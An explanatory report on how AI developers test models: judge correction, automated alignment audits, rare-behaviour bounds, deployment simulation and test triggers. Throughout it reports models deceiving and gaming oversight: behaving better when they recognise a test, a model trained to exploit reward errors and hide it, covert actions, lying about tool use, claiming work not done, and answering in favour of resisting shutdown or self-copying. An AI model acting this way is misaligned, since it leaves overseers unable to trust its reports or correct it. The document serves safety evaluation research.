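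This works only where people have correct solutions to train on. Barnett and Thiergart give known security vulnerabilities as a case where it might work. It can't rule out an ability to find kinds of vulnerability that no human has discovered, because there are no examples to train on. It also can't rule out abilities that nobody thought to test for, or abilities that appear only with a later, better scaffold.

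Barnett and Thiergart are right that no test sets an absolute upper limit on a model's abilities, but a conditional limit is often enough for developers. To judge the risk from ordinary criminals, evaluators need to get more out of the model than criminals could. They can do this if they have the model without its safety training, along with money and expertise that criminals lack. They lose this advantage if someone steals the weights, and they may never have had it over a well-funded government. A model acting on its own may also be able to do more than any tester managed to bring out. So a model's failure on a test can be good evidence about one risk and weak evidence about another.

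### Correcting a cheap judge with a few expert labels

Some errors are easier to deal with because evaluators can measure them. If a judge model marks thousands of answers and experts mark a small random sample, the sample shows how far off the judge is on average. Prediction-powered inference is a method that uses this to correct the judge's result. Each mark is 1 if the answer has the property of interest and 0 if it doesn't. The corrected rate is

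(judge's mean over N cases) + (mean of expert − judge over n cases)

In an invented example, a judge reads 10,000 of a model's answers to laboratory questions and marks 4% as giving dangerous help. Experts then mark another 200 answers from the same source, chosen at random, without seeing what the judge decided:

| | Expert: dangerous | Expert: not dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: dangerous | 7 | 1 |
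| Judge: not dangerous | 4 | 188 |

The judge missed four dangerous answers and raised one false alarm. The average difference is (4 − 1)/200, or 1.5 points, so the corrected rate is 5.5%.

The variance of the corrected rate is

Var(judge)/N + Var(expert − judge)/n

With 10,000 cases, the first term is tiny. The second is small because the expert and the judge agree on 195 of the 200 answers, where the difference is zero. The standard error is about 1.1 points. The expert labels alone also give 5.5% (11 out of 200), but with a standard error of 1.6 points. Matching the corrected estimate's precision with expert labels alone would take about 400 of them, so using the judge saves about 200 labels, or roughly $10,000 at an assumed $50 per label. The judge's uncorrected estimate of 4% has the smallest standard error of the three, only 0.2 points, but it is biased.

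The saving depends on how often the judge is wrong compared with how common the behaviour is. With more than ten disagreements in the 200 answers, meaning the judge was less than 95% accurate, the correction would do no better than the expert labels alone. An accuracy of 95% is barely better than the 94.5% a judge would get by never flagging anything. The correction is also uncertain because it is based on only five disagreements. If chance had produced two misses instead of four, the corrected rate would have been 4.5%.

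The experts must check a random sample of answers. If they checked only the answers the judge flagged, they would find none of the ones it missed, which is the same problem as giving Deep Dives only to flagged models. In the example, one flag in eight is false, so checking only flagged answers would lower the estimate from 4% to 3.5%, further from the true value. The sample must also come from the model under test, since the judge may make different mistakes on a new model's answers.

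METR did something similar on a small scale when it used the 31 failed patches to estimate how much valid work the tests reject. One error in 27 tasks is a rate of 3.7%, but with so small a sample, the true rate could be as high as 19%. METR had too few patches to estimate the rate for each model separately, so it used the same rate for all five.

The method corrects the judge to match the experts' standard, so any errors in that standard remain. METR's maintainers rejected 32% of patches that their own projects had once accepted, and collecting more labels from them would not remove that disagreement. In the biology trial, experts who marked participants by the fragments they requested would have reported 56 correct choices, and so would a judge corrected against those marks. Only the laboratory notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 participants had used the wrong fragments.

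## Cheap tests of alignment and rare behaviour

Someone has to interpret what the model did in an alignment evaluation, whereas a capability test can often rely on an answer key. To test whether a model would switch off its own monitoring, for example, a tester has to invent a workplace, give the model a job and a reason to interfere, play the other people and read the whole transcript. Language models can now do most of this work, which makes the tests cheap. The results are still hard to interpret, because the worst behaviour may be too rare to show up in a test and a model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested.

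### How an automated alignment test works

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is a tool that tests a model in many different situations and may find problems nobody was looking for. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) measures how often one chosen behaviour occurs. The third version of Petri works with Bloom. Anthropic has handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, an evaluation non-profit, so that people outside the company will see the results as neutral.

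Both tools use one model to test another. The target is the model under test, and the auditor is a model that plays everyone and everything the target deals with. A Bloom evaluation has four stages:

1. A researcher describes the behaviour, perhaps with example transcripts, and a model expands this into an account of how the behaviour arises and why it matters.
2. A model invents scenarios, each with a situation, a simulated user and instructions for the target.
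3. The auditor plays out each scenario, writing the user's messages and making up the results of any tools the target calls. It stops when the behaviour appears or the conversation reaches a set length.
4. A judge model scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the target showed the behaviour.

The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of transcripts that score 7 or more. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* describes the current version, in which the judge also scores how realistic the scenario was and whether the target seemed aware of being tested.

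Gupta and colleagues ran 100 scenarios for each model and behaviour, and repeated the whole process three times. If 12 of 100 transcripts scored 7 or more, the 95% interval for the rate would be about 7% to 20%. With 36 of 300, it would be about 9% to 16%. But these intervals assume that every scenario is different. Bloom can also make 50 scenarios by inventing ten and writing four variations on each. Such variations, like repeated runs of one task, can add much less information than new scenarios.

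The tools mainly save researchers' time. Gupta and colleagues designed and generated four benchmarks in only a few days. Rebuilding one of Anthropic's older tests in Petri took about 15 minutes, while the original took more than an afternoon. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) gives enough detail for a rough estimate of the computing cost. Two auditors each took a target through 181 scenarios, and three judges scored all 362 transcripts. If each transcript has 30 turns of 1,000 tokens and every model has the same input price as GPT-6 Astra, the input costs about $850 per target, or $2.30 per transcript, excluding the cost of the models' output.

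### Errors by the judge and the auditor

Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of several judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 agreed with them most closely, with a rank correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. With so few transcripts, the true correlation for Opus 4.1 could plausibly be from about 0.75 to 0.92. Both models also had an advantage because Gupta and colleagues had refined the judge's instructions by studying those models' mistakes.

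The same judge can also score the same transcript differently. When Anthropic had a judge score Petri transcripts twice, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. GPT-5 rated OpenAI's models as less misaligned than other judges did, which is a good reason to use judges from several companies. A sample of expert labels can correct a judge's average score, but not problems with how a scenario was run.

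Auditors make mistakes that change what the target does. Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as an auditor, confused its role with the target's in about 10% of transcripts and made at least one malformed tool call in about 30%. Other auditors asked leading questions. Anthropic's whistleblowing scenarios were meant to test whether a target would report wrongdoing on its own initiative, but some auditors asked the target whether any authorities should know, so the test measured its response to a hint instead.

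A weak auditor can make a model look better than it is, just as weak elicitation does in a capability test. In one of Bloom's checks, the target had instructions to become increasingly cheerful during a conversation. With most auditors, its average score was about 6 points above the ordinary model's, but with GPT-5 as the auditor, the difference was only 1 point. The auditor's settings also affect how models rank. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, Gupta and colleagues found agreement of 0.63 when they changed the length of the conversation, but only 0.38 when they changed how much the auditor reasoned. Even so, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the least bias towards itself in nearly every configuration, so a large difference between models can persist across settings.

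Tests can also exaggerate misbehaviour. In one test, some models tried to expose a company for dumping clean water into the ocean, which the documents in the scenario described as harmless. Anthropic suggests the models were following the conventions of stories, in which a secret memo usually means a crime. If so, their behaviour in the test might be weak evidence of what they would do in a real company.

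For these reasons, Anthropic treats Petri's scores mainly as a way to compare models. The absolute rate depends on how many of the scenarios could provoke the behaviour, which the tester chooses fairly arbitrarily. A developer can use the scores to see whether a new model is worse than the last one, but not to predict how many users will encounter a problem.

### Why rare behaviour is expensive to exclude

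Suppose a model misbehaves in a share p of uses. The chance that n independent test runs are all clean is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after n runs without the behaviour, a tester can be 95% confident that its rate is below 3/n.

After 3,000 clean runs, the rate of the behaviour could still be as high as 0.1%. If people then use the model 10 million times, there could be up to 10,000 cases. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take 3 million clean runs, or about $7 million at $2.30 each. Lowering the limit a thousandfold always costs a thousand times as much, whatever the price per run, so cheaper runs help only up to a point.

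If the judge detects only 60% of real cases, the limit rises from 3/n to 5/n. A judge that wrongly flags 1 transcript in 1,000 would also produce about 3,000 false alarms in 3 million runs, and someone would have to read them all.

The rule also assumes that the test runs are a fair sample of real use. If the scenarios are more provocative than ordinary conversations, the limit is probably too high for ordinary users. It may still be too low for someone deliberately trying to make the model misbehave.

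### Forecasting the worst cases from a small sample

A test run without misbehaviour provides little information because it doesn't show how close the model came to misbehaving. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more from each prompt by measuring its elicitation probability, the chance that a random response to it shows the behaviour. For example, if a model refuses a dangerous request 9,999 times out of 10,000, most tests would record no failures, but the request's elicitation probability is 0.01%.

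Much of the risk comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities, and a larger deployment will include more extreme ones. To predict these, Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score

ψ = −log(−log p)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores follow

log(1/n) = aψ + b

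where 1/n is the share of prompts that score above ψ. They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to the number of prompts expected in deployment. In practice, this means that −log p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

For example, suppose that among 1,000 test prompts the most dangerous has an elicitation probability of 0.1%, and the tenth most dangerous has one of 0.01%. In base 10, −log p falls from 4 to 3 between the top 1 in 100 and the top 1 in 1,000, a factor of 0.75. Applying the same factor again gives:

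| Number of prompts | Expected success rate of the most dangerous one |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4% |

A tester who sampled one response to each of the 1,000 prompts would probably have seen no failures. But if 100,000 people each wrote a prompt, the most effective one would cause a failure about once in 50 tries, and its author could keep trying it until it did.

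Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated prompts for each. They mostly measured the probability that the model would write a specific harmful answer, because a developer can calculate this without generating any responses. From samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they predicted the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time.

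The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If 72% of the same forecasts were within a factor of ten, the remaining 28% must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Most of these probabilities were tiny, so the errors were small in absolute terms. The method did better in a smaller experiment that sampled responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key piece of information. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of 1.5, but the experiment took at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 prompts.

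Jones and colleagues also tried the method on misaligned actions. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 sets of instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions about whether to seek power, resist shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by an average of 5 percentage points. However, a model's answer to such a question may not match what it does in a long task.

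The method assumes that prompts in deployment come from the same distribution as those in the test, but attackers change their prompts when they find something that works. The largest extrapolation was about a thousandfold, and a company with billions of prompts a day would have to extrapolate much further. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, a later analysis of the method's errors, finds that it usually overestimates the risk, which is the safer mistake. It can underestimate the risk when the test misses a rare group of dangerous prompts. If 1 prompt in 10,000 belongs to such a group, a test with 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of including none of them, while a deployment with a million will include about 100. When the test includes none, the line describes only the ordinary prompts, as *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) explains.

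Other researchers estimate how often a model fails on a given prompt. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* sets out the general problem of estimating probabilities too small to measure by plain sampling. One approach, importance sampling, generates responses from a less safe model and weights each by how much more or less likely the tested model is to write it. Angell, Singhal and colleagues applied such methods to realistic responses in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* and needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling.

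Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, also start from a less safe model, a version of Qwen 3 4B with its tendency to refuse removed. They blend its predictions for each word with the original model's, measure how often the blends comply with a harmful request, and extend the trend to the original model. They tested this on requests that the original had refused 100 times in a row. The method picked out the requests that would succeed at least once in 100,000 tries as well as plain sampling did, with up to 30 times fewer runs. This shows that the method ranks requests well, but not that its estimated rates are accurate. It works only for behaviour that is common in some available version of the model.

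### Tests built from real usage

Developers can avoid inventing scenarios by reusing real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI takes a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, cuts each off after a user message, and has the new model write the next reply. A judge model then checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including disallowed sexual content and lying about tool use. Because the conversations are a representative sample of real use, the rate of misbehaviour in the test directly forecasts the rate after release. OpenAI can later check the forecast by running the same judge on real traffic.

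Across three GPT-5 releases, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a log scale. This is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. A stricter test compares the simulation with a forecast that rates will stay the same as in the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat that forecast in only 11 of 20 categories and was no more accurate overall. But where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which is when a developer most needs a warning, it beat the forecast in 8 of 11 categories.

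The simulation also predicted changes in misbehaviour much better than OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, which come from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. For categories whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, it correctly predicted whether misbehaviour would rise or fall 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts. Prompts chosen because earlier models misbehaved on them are useful for finding weaknesses, but they aren't a representative sample of what users do.

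The largest error involved "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations with GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute the error to differences between the test software and the real product. They estimate that if the two had matched exactly, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

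Agents are harder to simulate because their tools can change live systems. Letting an unreleased model use those tools could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict, so another model has to simulate the tools' responses. When the simulating model had no extra resources, a GPT-5.4 judge mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6% of the time. Williams and colleagues then gave the simulating model the original session, a copy of the code, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. The figure rose to 49.5%, about what the judge would get by guessing.

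Outsiders, who don't have OpenAI's conversations, can use WildChat instead, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from it were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. For coding agents, *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes a method in which an auditor takes over real, public coding sessions and continues them. Each audit starts from an authentic history that would be hard for an auditor to write, and the tester can still steer towards situations of interest.

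Tests based on real usage can still miss rare behaviour. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. They suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for the oversampling afterwards. OpenAI's LASER tool, which searches for the conversations most worth testing, could help select them. A new model may also be able to do things that nobody asked of the old one, and no sample of old conversations will include those requests.

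### How often models recognise a test

Researchers measure evaluation awareness in several ways. They can show a model a finished transcript and ask whether it came from a test, which measures its ability to tell. They can search the target's written reasoning for unprompted remarks about being tested. They can also look for metagaming, which is reasoning about how someone will monitor or grade the work. Williams and colleagues used all three measures on GPT-5.2:

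| Measure | Alignment tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Identified as a test when asked | 98.9–100% | 5.4% |
| Remarks on being tested | 1.2–26.8% | 0.018% |
| Metagaming | 62–76% | 0.12% |

The simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones on every measure. The model recognised ordinary capability tests just as easily, often from obvious signs such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py.

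Test awareness can also grow during training. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, reported that a model's remarks about being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run. The 26.8% in the table comes from a different model and different tests, so the two figures don't form a trend. Both probably understate awareness, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

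There is good evidence that a model's awareness of being tested changes results. OpenAI and Apollo trained o3 to consider a set of rules against deception before acting, and the rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. OpenAI cautioned that better recognition of tests may have confounded this result. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, say that awareness has already influenced alignment tests of o3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Anthropic ran its existing tests on Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misbehaviour dropped to zero. Researchers then suppressed the internal activity associated with being tested, and the rate rose to about 8%. Changing a model's internals can have other effects, so the change itself may have caused some of that misbehaviour.

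### What realistic scenarios fix, and what they cost

Many small details reveal that an auditor is running a test. Anthropic found that the word "curious" was 233 times as common in messages from Petri's simulated users as in messages from real users, and that the simulated users asked almost six times as many questions. Some scenarios were dated before the end of the target's training data.

For Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote the scenarios and added a classifier that makes the auditor redo implausible messages. On Claude models, the median relative reduction in evaluation awareness was 21.7% from the rewriting alone, 37.2% from the classifier alone, and 47.3% from both together. But to make opportunities to misbehave less obvious, Anthropic had moved many of them later in the conversation and surrounded them with dull material, and some models never detected them. Several models then took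 fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, probably because they had missed these opportunities. A more realistic test can therefore produce a lower rate of misbehaviour for reasons unrelated to alignment.

Dish, an add-on for Petri, puts the target in a real coding product with the product's real instructions and tools. Some signs of a test remain because the auditor still makes up most of the tools' results, as Meridian Labs' *How Dish Differs from Petri* explains.

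Evaluators can also use more computing power to make audits more realistic. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) introduces a method in which the auditor drafts several versions of each message, and the target's own model criticises them and picks the most realistic. The paper measures realism by showing a model an audit and a real conversation side by side and asking which is real. With the method, three of the four targets chose the audit roughly three times as often, though still less than half the time. The method also roughly halved remarks about being tested.

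The same computing power would have let the auditor take up to 235 turns instead of 30, trying many branches of each conversation. This longer search produced more misbehaviour but made the audits less realistic. It is the better use of computing power if a developer wants to find as many failures as possible and the model rarely adjusts its behaviour to tests. Realism matters more when the developer wants to rely on an audit that finds no failures.

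The signs of a test that are hardest to remove come from the task itself. A chance to escape monitoring is suspicious however well the auditor writes the scenario, because real users almost never offer one. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* describes simulated tests for scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers, as "quite unconvincing", partly because current models don't know what oversight inside an AI company looks like. The blueprints are detailed specifications of a believable workplace, meant to make the opportunity to scheme seem natural. Tests built from real conversations avoid these signs but contain few such opportunities.

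### When a model can choose its answer

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, argues that a model able to recognise a test can choose its answer accordingly. If such a model has a goal that its developers would remove, it can best protect that goal by behaving well whenever they might be watching. An aligned model and a deceptive one would then both pass the test, so the developers couldn't use a pass to tell which they had.

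If a model behaves well in every test it recognises, and it recognises every test, no number of clean runs can set a limit on how often it misbehaves in real use. If it recognises 98.9% of tests, the lowest rate in the table, only about 33 of 3,000 clean runs are evidence of how it behaves in real use, and the 95% upper limit rises from 0.1% to about 9%. This calculation is pessimistic, because GPT-5.2 achieved that rate when asked directly whether it was being tested, and a model that could spot a test may not think about it while working.

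But the argument applies only to failures that a model has both a reason and the skill to hide. Current models flatter users, claim to have done work they haven't done and help with harmful requests, often in tests they could easily identify. Behavioural tests can still measure these failures, and Williams and colleagues were able to check their forecasts of some of them against what happened after release. In Petri 2.0, most models misbehaved about as often after the changes that made tests harder to recognise, which suggests that recognising tests had not greatly reduced those models' misbehaviour. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the same changes caused some models to miss the temptations to misbehave.

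Hubinger's argument is therefore strongest for negative results on tests for scheming and much weaker for positive ones. A positive result still isn't conclusive, as the models that reported clean water show. Making audits more realistic slightly increased concerning behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 but slightly reduced it in GPT-5.5, so a developer can't assume that awareness of being tested always makes a model look safer.

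### Planting a flaw to test the auditor

Nobody knows the true rate of most misbehaviour, so researchers check their tests on models they have deliberately given a flaw. Gupta and colleagues instructed models to show ten unusual traits, such as flattery, growing emotional attachment to users or deliberately poor work on AI safety research. They hid the instructions from the auditor and the judge, ran 50 scenarios on each altered model and compared it with the ordinary version. Their evaluation tool, Bloom, clearly separated the two for every trait except self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed just as often.

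This is an easy version of the problem, because Bloom started from the same description of each trait that the altered model had in its instructions, and the models did not conceal the trait. The result shows that Bloom can measure a known, open behaviour, but not that an auditor would find an unknown or concealed one.

For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers and to avoid admitting this. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth could only talk to the model, as in a behavioural evaluation, and failed. One team's failure is weak evidence for Hubinger's view that behaviour alone may not reveal a hidden goal.

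A developer can run a cheaper version of this exercise by planting flaws of varying difficulty and counting how many its own auditor finds. This estimates the test's sensitivity, which the 3/n rule otherwise treats as perfect. If the auditor catches a planted flaw in only 30% of the runs where it could appear, 3,000 clean runs provide as much assurance as 900 with a perfect auditor, and the limit is 0.33% instead of 0.1%. The true limit may be even higher, because researchers can plant only the flaws they have thought of.

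## When to run the expensive tests

An auditor that finds every planted flaw is of little use if developers run it only after giving the model access to their own code. Developers therefore need triggers, which are dates, amounts of compute, scores or events that oblige them to run a test. How early a trigger has to come depends on how quickly models improve and how long developers take to test them and respond.

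### How much room to leave

Suppose ability doubles every D months and a company starts a full assessment every T months. The assessment takes t months, and installing safeguards takes another r. In the worst case, a model scores just below the level at which the company would act. The company does nothing for T months, starts the next assessment, gets the results t months later and has safeguards in place r months after that. By then, ability has grown by a factor of

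2^((T + t + r)/D)

The company has to leave at least this much room between the score that triggers action and the level it regards as dangerous. This gap is the safety margin. If D is 4, T is 6, and t and r are both 1, the factor is 4, so a company that regards a 40-hour time horizon as dangerous has to act at 10 hours. With other doubling times and intervals, and t and r still at one month each, the results are:

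| Ability doubles every | Full assessment every | Growth before safeguards | Horizon at which to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 6 months | 4 times | 10 hours |
| 4 months | 3 months | 2.4 times | 17 hours |
| 89 days | 6 months | 6.7 times | 6 hours |
| 89 days | 3 months | 3.3 times | 12 hours |

Both doubling times come from measurements of time horizons. METR calculated the 89-day figure in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), using models released since 2024. In March it lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. AISI and Anthropic have since reported doubling times of about four months.

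The formula assumes that ability grows smoothly, but the growth rates are averages over many releases, and a single model can improve by much more or much less. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that Anthropic called an unreleased model a "noticeable improvement" on Claude Mythos 5, but a smaller leap than Mythos Preview had been. A release that quadruples ability would use up a fourfold margin at once.

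Growth could also speed up. One capability threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers a doubling of the rate of AI progress, plausibly due to AI doing the research. Doubling the rate halves D, which squares the factor, so a company that kept testing every six months would need a margin of 16 instead of 4 and would have to act at 2.5 hours instead of 10.

Test error needs a separate margin from capability growth. AISI's lower token budget made the frontier horizon on cyber tasks look about seven times shorter. A company that tested with that budget could have left a fourfold margin for growth and still run the expensive tests too late.

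Since T, t and r all count equally, a company can sometimes reduce the margin more cheaply by responding faster than by testing more often. For example, OpenAI says it starts work on safeguards when a system appears likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal decision. Its emergency response is much faster. Under the monitoring rules it described in August 2026, OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting concerning activity. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. The pause stops only that one job, and lasting safeguards take longer.

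At the other extreme, the laboratory trial with beginners took more than a year to set up. If t were 12 months, ability would grow eightfold before the result arrived, even with a four-month doubling time and no other delays. A trial like that can check whether a proxy works, but it is too slow to trigger safeguards.

### Gaps in what the tests cover

The formula also assumes that the first full assessment after a crossing will detect it. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) analyses the case where that assessment might miss the crossing.

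Their model puts danger on a single scale, with harder tests for higher levels. Let y be a system's true level and k(u) the rate at which the tests detect danger at level u. The evaluators' estimate is the highest level that any test detects. The chance that this estimate is no higher than some level x is

exp(−∫ k(u) du), with the integral running from x to y

This is the probability that every test between x and y failed to detect anything. If k is the same at every level, the estimate is too low by about 1/k on average, and the chance of having missed that a system crossed a threshold y* is exp(−k(y − y*)).

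In the main example, danger rises by one unit per time step, from 0 to 10, and the threshold is 5. The results below imply detection rates of about 2 for strong tests and 0.5 for weak ones. In the last two rows, the rate drops to 0.1 once danger exceeds 6, as it might if nobody had yet built tests for dangers that severe.

| Tests | Chance of never detecting the crossing | Average delay when detected |
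|---|---|---|
| Strong at every level | under 0.01% | 0.5 steps |
| Weak at every level | 8% | 1.5 steps |
| Strong up to level 6 | 9% | just under 0.5 steps |
| Weak up to level 6 | 41% | 1.27 steps |

The average delay can be misleading because it leaves out crossings that the tests never detect. This is why it is shorter in the last row than in the second, even though the tests in the last row are worse.

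If one unit of danger is one doubling of ability, weak tests add an average of 1.5 doublings to the margin even when they do detect the crossing. This multiplies a fourfold margin by 2.8, making it about elevenfold. Testing more often would not help, because in this model a test that has missed a danger will miss it again. Real tests vary from run to run, so repeating them does help a little. Still, a company that runs the same tests every month may be spending money on frequent testing that it should spend on harder tests.

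Bova and colleagues also simulate a company that invests heavily in tests at first and then cuts back under competitive pressure. Its estimates of danger get more accurate for a while, but then its models advance beyond what the tests can measure, and the error grows abruptly just past that point. Accurate early estimates are therefore weak evidence that the tests will keep up. Starting late is also expensive, because the company has to build more tests in less time, with less information about how fast danger is rising.

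One recommendation is to divide a limited budget between tests near the current estimate of ability and much harder ones. If a company tests only near the current estimate, its errors accumulate. If it tests only for the threshold, it may see no upward trend before the system crosses it and have no safeguards ready.

The model's numbers are illustrative, and it leaves out false alarms. Bova and colleagues also say that detection rates are hard to infer from real evaluations. The argument for building harder tests early depends only on tests being scarcer at levels that no system has reached, not on the exact rates.

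### What each trigger misses

A company can choose from five kinds of trigger:

| Trigger | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Full assessment every six months | Misses jumps between dates |
| Training compute | Test after every fourfold increase | Misses gains from better methods and tools |
| Proxy score | Full assessment when a proxy reaches its indicative threshold | Misses whatever the proxy misses |
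| Change in access or tools | Test before releasing the weights | Misses gains that build up gradually or outside the company |
| Incident | Test after a model escapes its test environment | Comes too late to prevent the first case |

A fixed date can also make the test worse. Anthropic's first policy required evaluations every three months. Anthropic (2026) reports finishing one round three days late in 2024 because its teams were still improving their elicitation. It then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. With a four-month doubling time, going from three months to six increases the necessary margin by a factor of 1.7. The change is worthwhile only if the extra time lets testers elicit enough additional ability to offset the larger margin. This is plausible, since Anthropic also found that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as letting the model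 reason step by step.

Compute triggers are easy to check because a company knows how much compute it has used, but they leave long gaps between tests late in training. Suppose a nine-month run uses compute at a steady rate and the company tests after every fourfold increase in the total used. If it tests at 2.25 months, when it has used a quarter of the compute, the next test is due at the end of the run, 6.75 months later. With a twofold step, the last gap is still 4.5 months. Training compute also doesn't reflect later gains from tools. For example, GPT-4 Turbo exploited vulnerabilities much more successfully with a better scaffold.

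A trigger based on access or tools would catch that improvement if the developer built the scaffold, but not if an outsider did. OpenAI's framework applies again when the company enables fine-tuning, releases a model's weights or adds a significant feature that makes the earlier assessment out of date. For better scaffolds and prompts created elsewhere, OpenAI says only that it will follow developments and reassess as needed.

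Unlike the other triggers, incidents show what a model does outside a test, but a company has to notice them. According to OpenAI, its monitoring before August 2026 concentrated on internal deployments and the largest reinforcement learning runs, and did not cover all training and use of models with tools. An incident can also interrupt the testing that it should prompt. CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* reports that Anthropic paused external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models for several weeks after Claude models got into outside systems during security tests. The pause was sensible, but it left a gap when outside evidence was particularly valuable.

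### How the companies' rules have changed

The first company policies scheduled tests largely by effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Doubling both the training compute and the efficiency of the algorithm quadruples effective compute. Anthropic's policy of September 2023 called for tests after every fourfold increase and every three months. OpenAI's draft framework of December 2023 required tests after every twofold increase and after a major algorithmic breakthrough. Google DeepMind's framework of May 2024 set a goal of testing after every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

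Anthropic's current policy gives an example in which effective compute grows ninefold a year. At that rate, the compute rules would have required tests about every 3.8 months at OpenAI, 7.6 at Anthropic and 9.8 at Google DeepMind, so the calendar rules would usually have come first at Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

Anthropic also planned a safety margin in compute: its tests were meant to give warning while a dangerous model was still a sixfold increase away. Tests were due at every fourfold increase, and the remaining factor of 1.5 was meant to let training continue during the evaluation. At ninefold growth a year, that factor allows about 2.2 months, close to the two months for t and r in the earlier example. But after a year Anthropic reported that its evaluations in one area had not been designed around the sixfold buffer, and that its techniques couldn't predict a buffer with confidence.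 It had relied on past results and rough predictions, and considered the risk of doing so minimal as long as abilities improved smoothly with scale.

The newer policies rely more on judgement. Since version 3.0 of its policy, in February 2026, Anthropic has had to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The reports cover every publicly deployed model, as well as internal models that Anthropic decides could pose significant additional risk. They give the company's evidence and reasons for going ahead. The policy sets a deadline for each report, but the report can draw on tests of any age. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

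OpenAI's 2025 framework does not set an increase in compute that triggers testing. It covers every frontier model the company plans to release, but it covers an update only if the update has a "plausible chance" of reaching a new threshold. During development, OpenAI selects a checkpoint for testing if its forecasts suggest the model could pose a severe risk before release. The Safety Advisory Group settles unclear cases.

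OpenAI added stricter practices in 2026. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes three stages (research, use by employees and release) with a safety review before a model can move to the next. In August, the company also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it trained and evaluated models at a smaller scale. Smaller runs are proxy tests that a company can complete before the expensive run begins, although they can't reveal abilities that appear only at the larger scale.

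Google DeepMind dropped its numerical steps in February 2025. Its framework instead described "early warning evaluations" with an alert threshold, set to warn that a model might reach a critical level before the next round of tests. This is the same idea as the safety margin. Without fixed steps, the company can adjust the gap between tests to the rate of progress, but outsiders can't check whether a particular test was late.

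Companies can sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's 2025 safety chapter asks them to run "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points throughout a model's life. Companies define these points themselves, using measures such as time, training compute, stage of development, user access and available tools. Depending on the results, they may have to test more thoroughly.

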